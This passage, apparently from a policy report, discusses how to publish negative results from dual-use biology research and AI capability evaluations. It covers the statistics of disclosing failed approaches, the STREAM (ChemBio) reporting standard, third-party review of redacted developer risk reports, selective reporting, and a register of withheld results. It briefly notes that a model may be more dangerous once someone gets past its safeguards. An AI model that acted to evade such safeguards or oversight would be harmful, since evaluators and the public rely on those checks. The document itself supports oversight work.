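
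The danger of publishing a list of failed approaches depends on how much of the search it covers. With *n* approaches and *k* named failures, the expected number of tries falls from (n + 1)/2 to (n − k + 1)/2, a reduction of k/(n + 1). Naming eight failures therefore cuts the expected number of tries by 73 percent if there are ten approaches, but by only 0.8 percent if there are a thousand. The reviewer needs a rough idea of how many approaches a competent person would consider.

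Experts usually try the most promising approaches first, which can make a list of their failures more informative. Suppose one of ten approaches works and the list rules out eight of the others. A searcher who picked at random would need 5.5 tries on average without the list and 1.5 with it, so the list would save four tries. A searcher who would have started with the same eight would need 9.5 tries on average without the list, so it would save eight.

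It is also possible that none of the ten approaches works. Suppose there was originally an even chance that one of them would. After eight failures, that chance falls to 1 in 6. A searcher who learns only that eight failed has good reason to give up, and may have to try all ten if they persist, but a searcher who knows which eight failed has to try only the other two. Publishing only the number of failures can therefore discourage attackers without helping those who persist.

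The list of names helps legitimate researchers for the same reason it helps attackers. If five laboratories are about to begin the same search, the list saves them about 20 experiments in total, some of which might be dangerous. The team can provide most of this benefit by sharing the list privately with those laboratories and publishing only the number.

The rule is to publish the question, design, sample size, uncertainty and conclusion, and to review the detailed record of failures as strictly as a record of successes. That record includes which designs failed, where people got stuck, and how experts corrected a model's wrong answers. Strict review can still end in publication, and a list of eight failures out of a thousand would normally pass. Some published items may need general wording, since even a precisely stated question could reveal a new route to harm.

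### A standard for reporting AI evaluations

For AI evaluations, a standard already covers most of what the rule says to publish. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out 28 criteria for reporting a model's results on chemical and biological benchmarks, after consulting 23 experts. A developer should explain:

- what threat the test is relevant to;
- how the team wrote and graded it;
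- how the team tried to bring out the model's full ability;
- how the model performed, with a measure of uncertainty;
- how people or another baseline performed;
- what the developer concluded.

Assessors give one point for each criterion that a report satisfies and half a point for partial compliance.

Several criteria address the weaknesses of negative results. The developer should state which safeguards were active during testing, which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, and whether it chose those scores beforehand. In one invented example, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60 percent, the level of a novice with an undergraduate science background, would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert troubleshooting skills. The test is easier than the real work, so a model that fails it probably can't do the real work. A score above 60 percent would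 mean only that the model needed further testing.

Developers can leave out hazardous details without losing points if they give those details to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and include that party's statement in the report. They can also redact much of a sample question, as long as readers can still see how complex it is.

McCaslin and colleagues stress that the standard measures the quality of reporting, so a developer could fully meet it by honestly describing a badly designed test. They also say it isn't sufficient for uplift trials. Project C's team could use most of the standard's headings, but it would also have to report how it recruited volunteers and assigned them to groups, and how many dropped out. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three model reports from spring 2025 with the standard. The reports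 predate the standard, so the comparison is more useful as a baseline for later reports than as a test of compliance.

### Checking what a developer has blacked out

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives three reasons for its redactions: some of the text is proprietary, some could help attackers, and some is preliminary analysis. Only the second is an information hazard. Someone who reads only the public version can't tell which reason applies to a particular redaction, or whether the missing text would weaken the conclusion.

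The biosecurity group SecureBio reviewed the unredacted chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and published its assessment. SecureBio described the review, by Andrew Liu, as "the first of its kind", according to the listing in Homeland Security Newswire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*. In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside assessors say major releases should get at least this kind of review. They want a third party to see all the non-public data behind a developer's judgement, ask follow-up questions and publish its own conclusions.

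A reviewer with that access should consider whether each hidden passage would be dangerous if published and whether it would change a reader's opinion of the developer's conclusion. A redaction that keeps dangerous information private can still mislead readers. For example, a developer might have good reason to hide the details of a test, but not the fact that the model did alarmingly well on it. The reviewer can report that result without revealing the details.

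SecureBio isn't completely independent of Anthropic. According to *SecureBio*, a summary page about the group, it helped develop several of the automated tests that Anthropic used on Mythos Preview. That experience makes SecureBio a better-informed reviewer, but it may also make the group slower to criticise those tests, so a second reviewer should check them.

METR also used non-public material when it reviewed another section of the February report. It expected Anthropic to revise the public text, so METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. It promised to update its review again if Anthropic's revisions materially affected its opinion. Other reviewers should do the same, because it lets readers see how an assessment changed while the developer was still revising its report.

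### Selective reporting and a register of withheld results

Legitimate secrecy about hazards can also hide results that a sponsor dislikes. McCaslin and colleagues warn about developers that report only the tests they ran with safeguards on, since the model may be more dangerous if someone gets past those safeguards. They also cite the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its medicine Vioxx for five years.

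A company can get a reassuring result by repeating a trial and publishing only one that finds no effect. Suppose a model helps novices and each trial has an 80 percent chance of detecting this. A single trial would miss the effect 20 percent of the time, but the chance that at least one of five independent trials misses it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent.

Selective attention to results can also exaggerate danger. If 20 teams test a model that gives no help, and each has a 2.5 percent chance of finding a statistically significant benefit by luck, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one will. A paper reporting that benefit would probably get the most attention.

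Registration would help outsiders notice the missing studies. Medical researchers already register trials before they begin, as the Active Site team did. A register of withheld results would go further by recording what happened to the findings. No such register seems to exist for dual-use research. Each entry could give:

- the general question and the type of study;
- when the study began and ended;
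- who holds the full record;
- the reason for withholding it;
- the date of the next review.

The entries wouldn't give results, but an attacker might still infer them. Suppose one study in ten succeeds, and teams withhold every success but only 5 percent of failures. About 69 percent of the withheld studies would then be successes, so an attacker could use the register to guess what works. If teams withheld successes and failures at the same rate, only 10 percent of the entries would be successes, and an attacker would learn almost nothing. This is another reason to review failures as strictly as successes.

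Every entry needs a review date because hazards change. Many fade as people fix weaknesses and public tools catch up, but Feilim Mac Gabhann pointed out that risks can also grow when new capabilities make old information more useful. A team that has already published can do little if the risk grows later. Jennifer Gibson of Dryad suggested adding warnings to the descriptions of public datasets, which would help honest users but wouldn't prevent deliberate misuse.

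Reviewing withheld results after a year is a reasonable default, though this is an untested judgement. The review should come sooner if a repair is complete or someone else publishes an equivalent result. Fast-changing AI systems may need shorter intervals. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic plans a new risk report every three to six months. Without a set date, a temporary restriction can easily become permanent, because the team moves on and no one has a reason to reconsider it.

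### If Project A fails or Project C finds nothing

Suppose Project A's model predicts the measurements withheld for testing clearly worse than the two simple alternatives. The team should publish what it tried to predict, how it trained and tested the model, how many measurements it withheld, and how the three methods compared, with margins of error. It can include the model's wrong predictions, because the measurements are already public. It can also release the code and weights, which would be of little use to an attacker.

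The decision is harder if the team has also made some of the predicted variants in a laboratory and found that they didn't work, because those failures are new data. A protein with 300 positions has 5,700 possible single changes, 19 at each position, so naming 30 failures would eliminate only about half a percent of the candidates in a random search. But the failures could cover most of a short list that experts consider promising, and another group could use them to train a better model. The virologist who would have reviewed a list of successes should therefore review the list of failures. If the virologist has no concerns, the team should publish the list. Otherwise, the team can publish the number of designs tested and offer the list to vaccine developers through managed access.

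Suppose Project C produces the null result described earlier, in which 15 of 75 people finish in each group and the confidence interval just excludes a doubling. The team should publish the question, the general nature of the tasks, the group sizes, the number of dropouts, the model versions, the active safeguards and the confidence interval. It should also state that it chose a doubling as its threshold in advance. It should conclude only that the model probably less than doubled the completion rate for these volunteers and tasks, not that AI doesn't help novices.

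The chats show in detail where volunteers got stuck and which suggestions didn't work. If the volunteers did ordinary laboratory exercises with a public model, most of this would be harmless, and the team could remove personal details and release a sample with the volunteers' consent. If they used a model without safeguards, or the outside monitor flagged hazardous answers, the team should withhold those chats. It should show the hazardous answers to the developer, which may be able to fix the model, and let an independent evaluator check the analysis without taking copies.

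The team should then register the withheld chats and review them after a year, or earlier if public models start giving equally good answers. Once public models do, the team would no longer need to withhold the answers for security reasons but would still have to protect the volunteers' privacy.
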